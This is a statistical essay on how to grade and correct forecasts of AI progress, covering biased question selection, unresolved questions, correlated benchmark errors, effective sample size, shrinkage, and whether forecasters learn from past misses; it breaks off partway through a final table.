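Questions about new benchmarks also tend to cover the period when scores climb fastest. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) found that at least one family of models had passed 80% on nearly all the pre-2025 reasoning benchmarks it examined, and that the unsolved ones were nearly all recent. Benchmark writers also favour tasks that a computer can grade. Epoch AI points out that the machine-learning problems in RE-Bench are tidy, with clear feedback and little to do in parallel, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. Tasks with quick feedback are probably also easier to train AI on, so AI may improve faster on them than on messier work.

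On balance, the selection of benchmarks probably makes forecasters' predictions of progress look too slow, but there are exceptions. Wei recalls in *Successful language model evals* that language models got good at summarisation and translation faster than researchers could develop good tests. Forecasters may have underestimated that progress too, but nobody could score their forecasts without good tests.

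Bold predictions about events seem to have the opposite bias. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, most of them about events that would be unusual in any given year. Of the 69 it has graded since 2018, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 did not. The authors think the misses were more often wrong about timing than direction. In 2023, for example, they predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, but it took longer. A grader who used only predictions like this would conclude that forecasters expect events too early, and would move AGI dates later.

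### Answering

Forecasters don't answer every question. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, 380 of the 421 respondents forecast the RE-Bench score, but only 317 forecast AI revenue or public concern about technology. Those two questions came last and had two of the survey's largest errors. The direction of the bias from missing answers is unknown. Including the people who stopped early would have made the revenue forecast worse if they knew less about economics, but would have changed it little if they were just busy.

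Even fewer people gave ranges, which were optional. For revenue, Epoch AI counted 111 valid 80% ranges, from about a third of those who answered the question, and 57.7% of the ranges contained the true figure. For RE-Bench, 149 people gave valid ranges, and 86.6% of the ranges contained the true result. People who volunteer a range may be better than average at estimating uncertainty, or just more confident, and these two possibilities would bias the results in opposite directions.

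Who takes part also affects whether a group's forecasts look too fast or too slow. Respondents who expected AI to outperform workers at every task before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the later group's slight advantage could easily be chance. A survey that attracted more people with short timelines would therefore have had higher median benchmark forecasts, which would have looked less slow. That is a reason to be careful about applying this survey's errors to the LEAP experts, who expect AGI much later.

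### Resolving

The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models could be in four areas. OpenAI raised three ratings, but in April 2025 it removed the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework, so nobody could score that question. The median forecaster had given persuasion a 40% chance of a higher rating. The table shows what the record would have looked like if OpenAI had kept the category.

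| Treatment of persuasion | Increases expected | Increases that happened | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the survey | 1.55 | 3 | 1.45 |
| Rating stays the same | 1.95 | 3 | 1.05 |
| Rating rises | 1.95 | 4 | 2.05 |

The forecasts look too slow in every row, but the gap in the last row is almost twice the gap in the second. The direction of the bias is unknown because nobody knows how OpenAI would have rated persuasion.

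Metaculus had about 40 overdue AI questions that their author never resolved. That number is large enough to matter because the 2021 analysis of the site's AI record covered only 64 resolved questions, according to Prieto. Those 64 included 41 yes-or-no questions about AI developments. The crowd expected 17.5 of the 41 to come true, and 11 did.

If all 40 overdue questions were also yes-or-no questions with the same average probability, the crowd would have expected about 17 to come true. If at least 24 had, the combined record would have shown a crowd that was too slow instead of too fast. Twenty-four seems high, since many overdue questions were probably waiting for someone to record that a deadline had passed without the event. But it is unclear how many were yes-or-no questions, so the direction is unknown here too.

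A question can also resolve against forecasters for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. Some Metaculus questions resolved with less progress than the crowd expected, apparently because nobody had attempted the task. In another case, a system met the technical requirements, but nobody had submitted the result to a journal, as the question required. Both kinds of resolution make it look as if forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* is meant to limit such problems by treating a question as being about the true answer, rather than what a named source publishes, unless its author says otherwise. This helps when a source disappears, but not when nobody runs the test.

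Many AI benchmarks are neglected. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks for language and computer vision, only 51% of which had results from at least three different dates. Of 1,079 progress curves from the better-documented benchmarks, 460 rose steadily, 378 flattened early and 241 stayed fairly flat before a sudden jump. A flat curve can mean that AI has reached the benchmark's ceiling, that the technology has stalled, or that researchers have lost interest.

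Companies also stop reporting scores on tests that their models have nearly solved. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that leading models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500. If a question about the best MMLU score is resolved using older models' results, it will understate progress and make it look as if forecasters predicted progress that was too fast. The effect is small in percentage points, because several models had already passed 90% on MMLU. Companies may also leave out a score because of cost or because it would look bad, so a missing score doesn't prove that a model has nearly solved the test.

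The way a benchmark is measured sometimes changes while a question is open. The FrontierMath question in the AI Digest survey started from OpenAI's own figure of about 24% for its o3 model, but resolved using Epoch AI's tests, which often give lower scores. Epoch AI's best result for o3 was 18.7%. The final score of 40.7% is a rise of 22 points on Epoch AI's tests, but only about 17 points from the starting figure that forecasters saw. This switch makes progress look slower and could hide a forecast that underestimated it. Most of the tasks in the OSWorld benchmark changed in July 2025, and it is unclear whether this raised or lowered scores.

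Graders can also remove predictions after scoring them, as the AI Futures Project did with the older benchmark and computing predictions in its second grading of *AI 2027*. The two omissions probably moved the average in opposite directions. The group also skipped a prediction about the largest Chinese AI company's computing budget because it had too little data. Dropping old predictions makes sense when measuring the current pace, but it means the second result can't replace a score for the whole scenario.

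### Publicising

People usually hear about a forecasting record through its most surprising results. For example, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts is better known for its result than for the conditions that produced it. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) says that people often cite the study to show that experts can't outperform random guessing. But the experts had less reason to do their best, because the study had no public winners or losers and Tetlock had promised them anonymity.

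Reviews of AI forecasts also give surprising errors more attention. Epoch AI's review calls the revenue error its most striking result, and a forecast that missed the FrontierMath score by less than one point is much less memorable. The State of AI Report gives every prediction a one-line explanation and publishes separate articles about some notable misses. This is a sensible way to learn from mistakes, but anyone who reads only the articles will overestimate how often the report's predictions are wrong.

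The errors people retell probably make forecasters seem to underestimate AI progress more than they do. It is news when AI passes a test years earlier than predicted, but there may be nothing to report when a predicted breakthrough fails to happen. Broken promises by AI company leaders are an exception, since critics have a reason to keep track of them. Nobody seems to have counted how often people retell each kind of error, so the size of this bias is unknown.

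### How the mix of questions can reverse the result

The choice of questions can determine the direction of a correction, even if every forecast is scored correctly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster's average error ratio is 0.5 for benchmarks, 0.8 for revenue and 1.5 for computing power. Two graders each score 20 of her forecasts, take the geometric mean of the error ratios, and apply it to her ten-year median wait for AGI.

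| Question list | Benchmarks | Revenue | Computing power | Pooled error ratio | Corrected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly computing | 4 | 2 | 14 | 1.13 | 11.3 years |
| Mostly benchmarks | 14 | 2 | 4 | 0.65 | 6.5 years |

The forecaster is equally good in both rows. Adding more questions in the same proportions would only make each grader more certain of a different answer. Prieto's tournament contained opposite errors of this kind, so his finding of no overall bias depended partly on how many questions of each type Open Philanthropy had commissioned.

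### Weighting the categories

The grader can average the errors within each category and then weight the categories by their relevance to AGI. If $w_c$ is the weight for category $c$ and $\bar{e}_c$ is its average log error ratio, then

$$k = \exp\left(\sum_c w_c\,\bar{e}_c\right)$$

where the weights add up to 1. Both graders in the example now get the same answer if they use the same weights. Equal weights give a corrected wait of 8.4 years. Someone who thinks benchmarks are the best guide might give them 60%, revenue 30% and computing power 10%, which gives 6.4 years. Someone who trusts revenue more might use 20%, 60% and 20%, which gives 8.3.

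The AI Futures Project made a similar choice when it averaged its *AI 2027* scores by category. The weights are still a judgement, and a grader who has seen the results can choose weights that give the answer she expected. She should publish the weights before scoring anything, or show the answers under several sets of weights.

Weighting also makes the estimate less precise if the important categories have few questions, and it can't correct for a category with none. With the 60/30/10 weights, the grader with mostly computing questions puts 90% of the weight on six of her 20 questions. If the questions are independent and equally noisy, her estimate is only about as precise as a simple average of seven questions.

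### Fixing the list in advance

If a list of questions is fixed before anyone knows the answers, a grader can't drop inconvenient ones later. The State of AI Report comes close to this. It never edits a prediction after publishing it, and it gives a verdict and a reason for each one. Readers can therefore check the grading, which matters because many verdicts are debatable. Of the ten predictions from 2025, two came true, three did not and five partly did. The success rate is 20% if the partial ones count as failures, 45% if they get half credit and 70% if they count as successes.

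A fixed list of questions can still be unrepresentative, and some of its questions will become less useful. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) rated 29 of 60 language benchmarks as highly saturated, meaning the top five models' scores were too close to distinguish reliably. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were highly saturated. Keeping the test questions private did not seem to help, though only four benchmarks had private questions.

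The exact share depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the noise in each score. Unusually, they used the square root of the number of test questions, so they treated a 500-question benchmark as if it had about 22. This makes scores look noisier and benchmarks look more saturated. When they used the full number, the ranking of benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18% stayed in the same one of the five saturation bands. Even so, anyone fixing a list of benchmarks for several years should expect some to become saturated, and should name replacements at the start.

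### Drawing questions at random

A grader can draw questions at random instead of choosing each one herself. For example, she could draw 20 of the 190 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues found in 61 reports by major AI developers, and ask forecasters to predict the best score on each in two years' time. Her sample would represent the 190 much better than a list of her favourites.

But companies chose what went into the pool. They have reasons to report tests on which their models do well, and the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* points out that the most popular benchmarks are the most likely to attract further use. A broader pool would include many benchmarks with results from too few dates to score progress. If the grader drew 20 benchmarks at random from the collection that Ott and colleagues compiled, she would no longer be choosing the questions, but only about ten would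 have results from three or more dates.

For LEAP's definition of AGI, a better pool to draw from would be a list of the non-physical tasks people do at work. A random sample would include dull and awkward tasks that nobody has made into a benchmark. But testing AI on them would be expensive, and experts would have to judge many of the results.

### Reporting every question

A grader can at least publish every question she wrote, including those she withdrew, annulled or never resolved. Readers could then calculate the best and worst cases, as with the persuasion rating. If 20 of 30 questions have answers and the other ten could go either way, the full record might be very different from the scored one. Full reporting also corrects the effect of publicity for anyone who reads past the headline. It can't include questions that nobody thought of, and it leaves out those that people thought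 of but didn't write because they would be too hard to resolve.

### Questions that can be scored and questions that matter

Metaculus recommends Tetlock's clairvoyance test, which a question passes if someone who could see the future could say for certain how it resolved. Metaculus gives the example of whether an AI will show a goal that its creators did not supply, which does not clearly pass. The site agrees that the answer would be great to know, but suggests replacing such questions with several narrower ones. Its own AGI question does this by combining four tests. An AI could meet all the narrow criteria, however, without doing what the original question was about.

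*Best practices for question writing* lists, among common failures, terms such as "AGI" that can have many meanings and questions that resolve in some trivial way. shash42 gives an example from PostTrainBench, which tests whether AI agents can improve small language models within ten hours. The test is meant to track progress towards AI that improves itself, but the best agents mostly train the small models on the recorded reasoning of stronger ones. A company with the world's best model could not improve it this way, because there would be no stronger model to copy.

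Forecasting researchers disagree about how much benchmarks can contribute. Phan and colleagues think a high score on their exam would show expert-level performance on academic questions but would not alone suggest AGI. Epoch AI wants researchers to collect more data on AI's real-world effects, partly because forecasters had less data for questions about them. Some people with long timelines accept that benchmark scores will rise quickly but doubt that this brings AGI much closer, so their errors in forecasting benchmarks would be a poor basis for correcting their AGI dates.

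Questions can be broader when experts judge the outcome. LEAP's AGI question can be resolved because the panelists themselves decide the answer, but that answer then depends partly on how their opinions change. For correcting AGI forecasts, a few broad questions like this seem more useful than many precise ones about supercomputers, even if they are graded less consistently. Broad questions can still be hard to settle, as Ajeya Cotra found with her birthday party task, which is closer to ordinary work than most benchmarks are.

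## How much a small set of correlated outcomes can show

A grader can choose her questions fairly, include the open ones and publish every result, and still have too few independent outcomes to justify a correction. For example, a short calculation using the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey for 2025 gives a very imprecise answer.

### The pace implied by five benchmarks

A rough pace multiplier for each benchmark is the actual gain divided by the gain that the median forecaster expected. The starting scores include results from OpenAI's o3 model. The last column repeats the calculation with log-odds.

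| Benchmark | Forecast gain | Actual gain | Pace multiplier | Pace multiplier in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.49 | 0.52 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 16.3 points | 9.2 points | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Cybench | 27 points | 47 points | 1.74 | 1.93 |
| OSWorld | 35.5 points | 48.1 points | 1.35 | 1.37 |
| FrontierMath | 16 points | 16.7 points | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Geometric mean | | | 1.08 | 1.07 |

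By this measure, AI progressed about 8% faster than forecast. To see how firm that is, take the logarithms of the five multipliers. Their average is 0.078 and their standard deviation is 0.42. Dividing 0.42 by the square root of five gives a standard error of 0.187. With only five outcomes, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the average (the figure comes from the $t$-distribution with four degrees of freedom):

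$$\exp(0.078 \pm 2.78 \times 0.187) = 0.64 \text{ to } 1.82$$

The five results are compatible with progress at anywhere from two-thirds of the forecast speed to nearly twice the forecast speed. The matching correction would multiply forecast waits by anything from 0.55 to 1.56. If the true multiplier were 1.08, a grader would need roughly 110 independent benchmarks with this much scatter to rule out a multiplier of 1.

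A gain in points is only a rough measure of pace, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how steeply scores rise, as Epoch AI notes. RE-Bench scores are not percentages, so the log-odds column uses each score divided by 1.82, Epoch AI's estimate of the theoretical maximum. In log-odds, the average barely changes, but the interval widens to between 0.57 and 2.0 because the misses on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench are both larger.

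Other reasonable choices change the average slightly more. With the starting scores from before o3, the geometric mean of the original multipliers is 1.15. It is 1.14 if o3's starting score on FrontierMath comes from Epoch AI's own tests, as the final score does. Epoch AI reports separate analyses suggesting that 5 to 10% of the SWE-bench Verified questions are flawed. If the highest achievable score on that benchmark is really 90%, the log-odds average falls to 1.00. All these figures are well inside the interval.

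Leave-one-out analysis removes each outcome in turn and recalculates the average, to check whether any single outcome is deciding the answer.

| Benchmark removed | Geometric mean of the other four |
|---|---|
| Cybench | 0.96 |
| OSWorld | 1.02 |
| RE-Bench | 1.09 |
| FrontierMath | 1.09 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.27 |

The correction changes direction if Cybench, a test with 40 tasks, is removed, and more than triples if SWE-bench Verified is removed. Neither benchmark should be excluded, since there were understandable reasons for both misses and a grader who removed only the inconvenient one would be choosing the result. But an estimate that depends this much on one test is a poor reason to move an AGI date.

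### Why the interval is still too narrow

The calculation treats the five results as independent, but a better way of training models can raise all five scores in the same year. Suppose each outcome has variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average combines $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances:

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

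An average of independent outcomes would have variance $\sigma^2$ divided by their number. The effective sample size, the number of independent outcomes that would give the same precision, is therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced this adjustment in 1965, and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives it for repeated answers from an AI model. With a correlation of 0.5, five outcomes count as 1.7 independent outcomes, and a hundred count as 2.0. The effective number never exceeds $1/\rho$, however many outcomes there are. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives the same limit for groups of agents voting together. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found similar limits for estimates from information sources with related errors.

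Correlation causes a second problem here. A surprise that moves all five benchmarks by the same factor does not change the scatter between them, so the standard deviation of 0.42 leaves it out. If the correlation is $\rho$, the scatter within one year shows on average only a fraction $1-\rho$ of the full variance. Correcting for both problems multiplies the standard error by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

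For five outcomes with a correlation of 0.5, that is the square root of six, or about 2.4.

| Correlation between errors | Five outcomes count as | A hundred outcomes count as | 95% interval for the pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | 0.64 to 1.8 |
| 0.15 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 0.53 to 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.30 to 3.9 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.17 to 6.9 |

These wider intervals are for the forecasters' lasting bias, which is the quantity needed to correct their next forecast. If the aim were only to describe how they did on benchmarks in 2025, the year's shared surprise would count as part of their error, and the interval in the first row would be closer to correct.

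The effective number of independent outcomes also depends on what the grader wants to estimate. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) describes 1,000 clustered records that were about as informative as 217 independent ones for estimating the median, but 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. A set of AI outcomes could similarly be more useful for checking the far end of a forecast than its centre.

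### How strongly AI results move together

Recent measurements of benchmark scores suggest high correlations. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It was 0.79 within a category such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 between categories. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared 96 versions of AI models that had scores on the same 12 benchmarks in July 2026. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average of 0.79. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, calculated that the six scores on one popular leaderboard vary along only about 1.7 independent dimensions. (This is a different measure from effective sample size, so the match with the 1.7 above is a coincidence.)

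Putting 0.79 into the formula would be a mistake, because it is the correlation between scores and the formula uses the correlation between forecast errors. Newer and larger models tend to do better on everything, so scores correlate across models even if nothing surprising happens. Suppose two benchmarks both rise by 20 points a year, as a forecaster expects, apart from small misses with unrelated causes. The scores are almost perfectly correlated, but her errors are uncorrelated. Errors can also be correlated when the tests have little in common, for example if a forecaster is too cautious about every benchmark.

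Correlations between scores are closer to what a grader needs once the predictable part of progress is removed. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fits a straight line to scores by release date and measures how far 19 models fall above or below it on five benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71 after this adjustment, compared with 0.82 for the raw scores. Individual pairs ranged from 0.47, for school arithmetic and graduate-level science, to 0.90, for school arithmetic and coding. Zhu cites an earlier study, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), in which adjusting for model size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu's own adjustment for release date reduced the share of common variation due to a single factor from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the interval around that drop included zero.

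Even these figures mostly reflect differences in quality between models released at about the same time. A forecaster predicting the best score on a given date does not need to know how far behind the other models will be.

How correlated forecast errors are across benchmarks depends partly on why scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. One underlying ability might drive performance on every task, in which case an unexpected advance should produce surprises on every benchmark. Or companies might be improving each skill separately, but all at the same time because customers want all of them. Surprises could then affect fewer benchmarks, though an unexpected jump in spending would still affect them all. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the second possibility. Anthropic's models in that dataset were unusually good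 at carrying out tasks on a computer but not at advanced mathematics. If that pattern is general, errors on OSWorld and FrontierMath may be less correlated than the scores suggest.

Prieto's tournament gives a rough estimate of how correlated forecast errors are. Its 32 benchmark questions covered only 13 benchmarks, with answers due in June 2021, January 2022 and February 2023. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, the same score of 90.94% settled all three questions. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines the correlation within a cluster as the share of total variance that comes from differences between clusters. When Prieto's outcome percentiles are clustered by date, the correlation between different benchmarks is about 0.14, and when they are clustered by benchmark, the correlation between questions is about 0.46.

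The estimated correlation of 0.14 is encouraging, but it comes from three dates, and a rough 95% interval runs from zero to about 0.9. It also predates the period when one family of language models was setting records on most tests. A correlation of 0.5 between errors on current benchmarks is therefore an assumption. It means that the error shared across benchmarks in a typical year is as large as the scatter between them, each a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. That seems plausible for recent years, though 0.15 could also be defended.

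### What correlation does to significance tests

Across 41 yes-or-no questions, fewer AI developments occurred than Metaculus users expected. An analyst put the chance of such a shortfall at 2.5%, but warned that this assumed the questions were independent and that the true probability was probably higher.

Even a small correlation between the questions makes the total much more variable. If the questions are independent, the standard deviation of the total is about three developments. A correlation of 0.05 between every pair triples the variance, because $1 + 40 \times 0.05 = 3$. Under a normal approximation, this raises the 2.5% tail probability to about 13%. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 19%, and the 41 questions then carry about as much information as eight independent ones.

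Correlated outcomes also cause problems for researchers who score experts on questions with known answers. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) examined a standard method that gives experts more weight if their stated ranges matched the outcomes of test questions. The method assumes the test questions are independent. In simulations with related questions, it rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three social science studies, 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

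Calleo also shows that an ideal expert's errors can be correlated. Even if she gives the right probabilities for oil prices and for growth in several countries, one unexpected recession can put every outcome at the low end of her ranges.

### Resampling whole clusters

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by reusing the data. The grader draws five times at random from the five pace multipliers, allowing repeats, and calculates the geometric mean of the draws. She does this thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. With five outcomes there are only 3,125 possible sets of draws, so she can list them all instead, which gives a range of 0.76 to 1.43.

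The bootstrap range is narrower than the original 0.64 to 1.82, but it isn't an improvement. The bootstrap can only reuse five values, and with so small a sample it tends to understate the variation. It also ignores any correlation between outcomes, because it draws benchmarks one at a time.

A cluster bootstrap resamples whole groups of related outcomes. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026), a study of economic forecasts, has 70 quarterly targets, but each forecast is made a year ahead, so neighbouring targets overlap and the 70 count as only about 20 independent ones. To check its main results, the study uses a version of the cluster bootstrap for outcomes that follow each other in time, resampling blocks of four consecutive targets.

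For AI questions, the year is probably the natural cluster, since one set of new models tends to produce most of a year's results. Questions that repeat the same benchmark could also form clusters. But if the outcomes are clustered by year and all come from 2025, every draw contains the same cluster and the interval has no width. Leaving out one year at a time also fails, because no outcomes remain. The grader then has to assume a value for the correlation, as in the table above, and show how the answer changes with it.

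### Shrinking an uncertain correction

A grader with a weak estimate can use shrinkage, which applies only part of the correction the estimate implies. The more uncertain the estimate is, the smaller that part is.

The simplest version assumes normal distributions on the logarithmic scale. Let $\hat b$ be the estimated bias and $v$ its variance (the standard error squared). Before seeing the results, the grader thinks the true bias is probably near zero, with a standard deviation of $\tau$. Her best estimate afterwards is

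$$b_{\text{shrunk}} = w\,\hat b, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + v}$$

where $w$ is the share of the correction that survives. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.3, which means she expects about two-thirds of forecasters to have lasting pace multipliers between 0.74 and 1.35. For the five benchmarks:

1. If the errors are independent, $v = 0.187^2 = 0.035$.
2. The surviving share is $0.09 / (0.09 + 0.035)$, or 72%, and the multiplier of 1.08 becomes 1.06.
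3. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, $v$ is six times as large, at 0.21.
4. The surviving share is $0.09 / (0.09 + 0.21)$, or 30%, and the multiplier becomes 1.02.

The effect is easier to see with a larger correction, since 1.08 was already close to 1. Suppose a forecaster's record suggests halving her predicted waits, a correction as uncertain as the one from the five benchmarks. The full correction would turn a ten-year wait into five years. With shrinkage, the wait would be 6.1 years if the errors are independent, or 8.1 if their correlation is 0.5.

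The surviving share depends heavily on $\tau$. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 10% if $\tau$ is 0.15 and 63% if $\tau$ is 0.6. A grader who starts out confident that forecasters are unbiased will therefore conclude that they need almost no correction, and five benchmarks from one year can't do much to change her mind. With $\tau$ at 0.3, shrinkage narrows the interval from 0.30–3.9 to 0.63–1.7, but only because of her starting assumption.

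Ideally she would estimate $\tau$ from how much lasting bias varies between groups of forecasters, but that requires records for several groups over several years. Croushore halved the corrections to inflation forecasts, which amounts to setting $w$ at 0.5 in advance. This is cruder than estimating $\tau$ but harder to manipulate.

Shrinkage also needs a sensible target. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) pulled each forecast towards the average for a group of related questions, using a well-known formula to set the amount from the data, and found no meaningful improvement in Brier scores. That average may be a poor target because related questions can have different answers. Shrinking a bias correction towards zero is easier to defend because it moves the corrected forecast back towards what the forecaster believed.

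### Why another year adds more than more questions

To see what would improve the estimate, split each error into a lasting bias, a surprise shared by everything in that year, and a part specific to the question. With $m$ questions in each of $Y$ years, the variance of the estimated bias is

$$v = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{year}}}{Y} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{Y m}$$

Adding questions in the same year reduces only the second term, while adding years reduces both. The table takes its scatter from the five benchmarks and assumes a correlation of 0.5 within each year, independence between years, and $\tau = 0.3$.

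| Record | Total questions | Effective sample size | Share of the correction that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, 5 questions | 5 | 1.7 | 30% |
| One year, 100 questions | 100 | 2.0 | 34% |
| Two years, 5 questions each | 10 | 3.3 | 46% |
| Five years, 1 question each | 5 | 5.0 | 56% |
| Five years, 5 questions each | 25 | 8.3 | 68% |

Another 95 questions about 2025 would barely increase the effective sample size, while five questions about a different year would double it. Biologists and doctors use the same arithmetic to plan their studies. *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions* gives the example of 20 cells from each of ten rats. With a correlation of 0.5 between cells from the same rat, the 200 cells count as about 19 independent cells. If all 200 came from one rat, they would count as two. For surveys of patients, *Intra-cluster correlation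 coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* notes that when patients at the same practice are very alike, the effective sample size approaches the number of practices.

Asking more questions in one year can still show whether benchmarks and revenue need different corrections, since a surprise that affects both equally cancels out of the difference between them. Extra questions also help more if the correlation is low. At a correlation of 0.15, a hundred questions in one year count as 6.3 independent ones, about the same as five questions in each of two years.

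Different years give independent evidence only if the periods the forecasts cover don't overlap. Suppose a forecaster predicts in December 2024 what AI will do by the end of 2025 and by the end of 2026. A breakthrough in early 2025 affects both outcomes, so they are not two separate years of evidence. A new forecast for the end of 2026, made in December 2025, would come much closer to being separate evidence, because she would already know about the breakthrough when she made it.

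AI Digest ran another survey for 2026, so a second year of results should soon be available. But its respondents could see how the 2025 forecasts had turned out before they answered, and may have changed how they forecast.

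## Whether past errors predict future errors

A second year of results would help a grader measure a forecaster's bias, but it would also give the forecaster a chance to correct that bias. Suppose the events she forecast have arrived in half the time she predicted, and she responds by cutting her median forecast for AGI from ten years to five. A grader who then multiplies the five years by her old error ratio of 0.5 gets 2.5 years and counts the same evidence twice.

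If $q$ is the share of her old bias that remains in the new forecast, measured on a logarithmic scale, the right multiplier is

$$k_{\text{new}} = k^{\,q}$$

With $k = 0.5$ and a new forecast of ten years, the corrected wait is five years if she has changed nothing ($q = 1$), 7.1 if she has removed half of her bias, and ten if she has removed all of it. If she has overcorrected, $q$ is negative and the corrected wait should be longer than ten years. Shrinkage separately adjusts for uncertainty about the old bias. In the previous section, it weakened an uncertain halving, so the corrected wait was 8.1 years instead of five. If she has also removed half of her bias, the wait is 9.0 years.

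### Habits that might last

A forecaster who underestimates an exponential growth rate will keep making the same mistake until she revises the rate. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* that superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected spending on training AI models to grow by 6 to 11% a year. Epoch AI's range was 34 to 91%. Over seven years, spending would double at 11% a year, grow nearly eightfold at 34%, and grow more than ninetyfold at 91%.

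The superforecasters were also cautious about algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same performance from less computing power. They expected efficiency to multiply by 1.2 to 1.6 a year, while Epoch AI estimated 1.6 to 4.5. Because Epoch AI's figures are estimates, these gaps are not confirmed forecasting errors. But the tournament's forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was already wrong when *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* appeared.

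Ajeya Cotra's forecast of METR's time horizon shows that a forecaster can repeat an error while trying to avoid it. In January 2026 the record was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra guessed that the true time horizon would pass 100 hours by December. If her January distribution was bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, 100 hours was at about its 99th percentile.

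The evidence for her new guess was noisy. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure the year-end figure. Still, she concluded that her earlier guess, though it allowed for faster progress, had not allowed for enough.

Forecasters may also hold back from extreme answers because of how other people react. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Several people in the field, including some she considered more bullish than herself, told her this seemed a bit high. After the Opus 4.6 result, 10% seemed about right to her again.

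People who expect fast progress can still underestimate it. Epoch AI thought the respondents to the AI Digest survey were probably more bullish about near-term AI than almost anyone else, but the respondents' median revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure.

### Signs of learning

Peter Mühlbacher, who works for Metaculus, asked Prieto whether the benchmark bias in his tournament was a statistical artefact or a real bias that would persist. He also asked for the probability that Metaculus would underestimate benchmark progress again on a similar number of new questions. Prieto replied that he was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated progress so far, but he gave no figure for the new questions. He wrote that forecasters might have learned to be more bullish, or AI progress might slow down. He would not bet on a slowdown, but he expected that forecasters had already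 learned somewhat, and said that he certainly had.

The 80% is therefore a judgement about the past, and using it as the chance of another underestimate would ignore the rest of his answer. Prieto was less worried about the other categories. He attributed the biggest misses on computing power to a temporary spike in graphics chip prices, so there is little reason to expect those errors again.

Some apparent bias may also come from the forecasting software. Hypermind, which hosted Jacob Steinhardt's contest on AI benchmarks, limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. One participant, commenting on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), thought there was a 40% chance that without this limit his 90% range would have included the result on MMLU, the exam benchmark. He was 90% sure his range would still have missed the result on MATH, the mathematics benchmark.

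The MATH miss changed how some people forecast. Eli Lifland moved his AGI median from 2060 to 2050 in July 2022, noting that he and the crowd had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. A participant in the 2022 tournament cited the same miss as a warning not to underestimate progress, but both groups in that tournament underestimated progress on MATH again.

Forecasters can also apply a lesson too widely. Some AI Digest respondents expected SWE-bench Verified to approach its ceiling in 2025 because earlier benchmarks had saturated quickly once their scores began to climb. SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the five benchmarks on which the median forecast was too high.

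### Applying a 2022 correction to 2025 forecasts

The AI Digest survey can be used to test whether the 2022 errors would have made a useful correction. The best MATH score at the time of the tournament was 50.3%. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) gives the AI experts' median forecast for 2024 as 80%. Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) gives the best score by the start of 2025 as 94.8%. The gain was therefore 1.5 times what the experts expected when measured in percentage points, or 2.1 times when measured in log-odds. The table takes the gains the 2025 respondents expected from the scores after OpenAI announced o3, and multiplies them by each of these ratios.

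| Benchmark | Median forecast | Corrected in points | Corrected in log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.34 | 1.53 | 1.13 |
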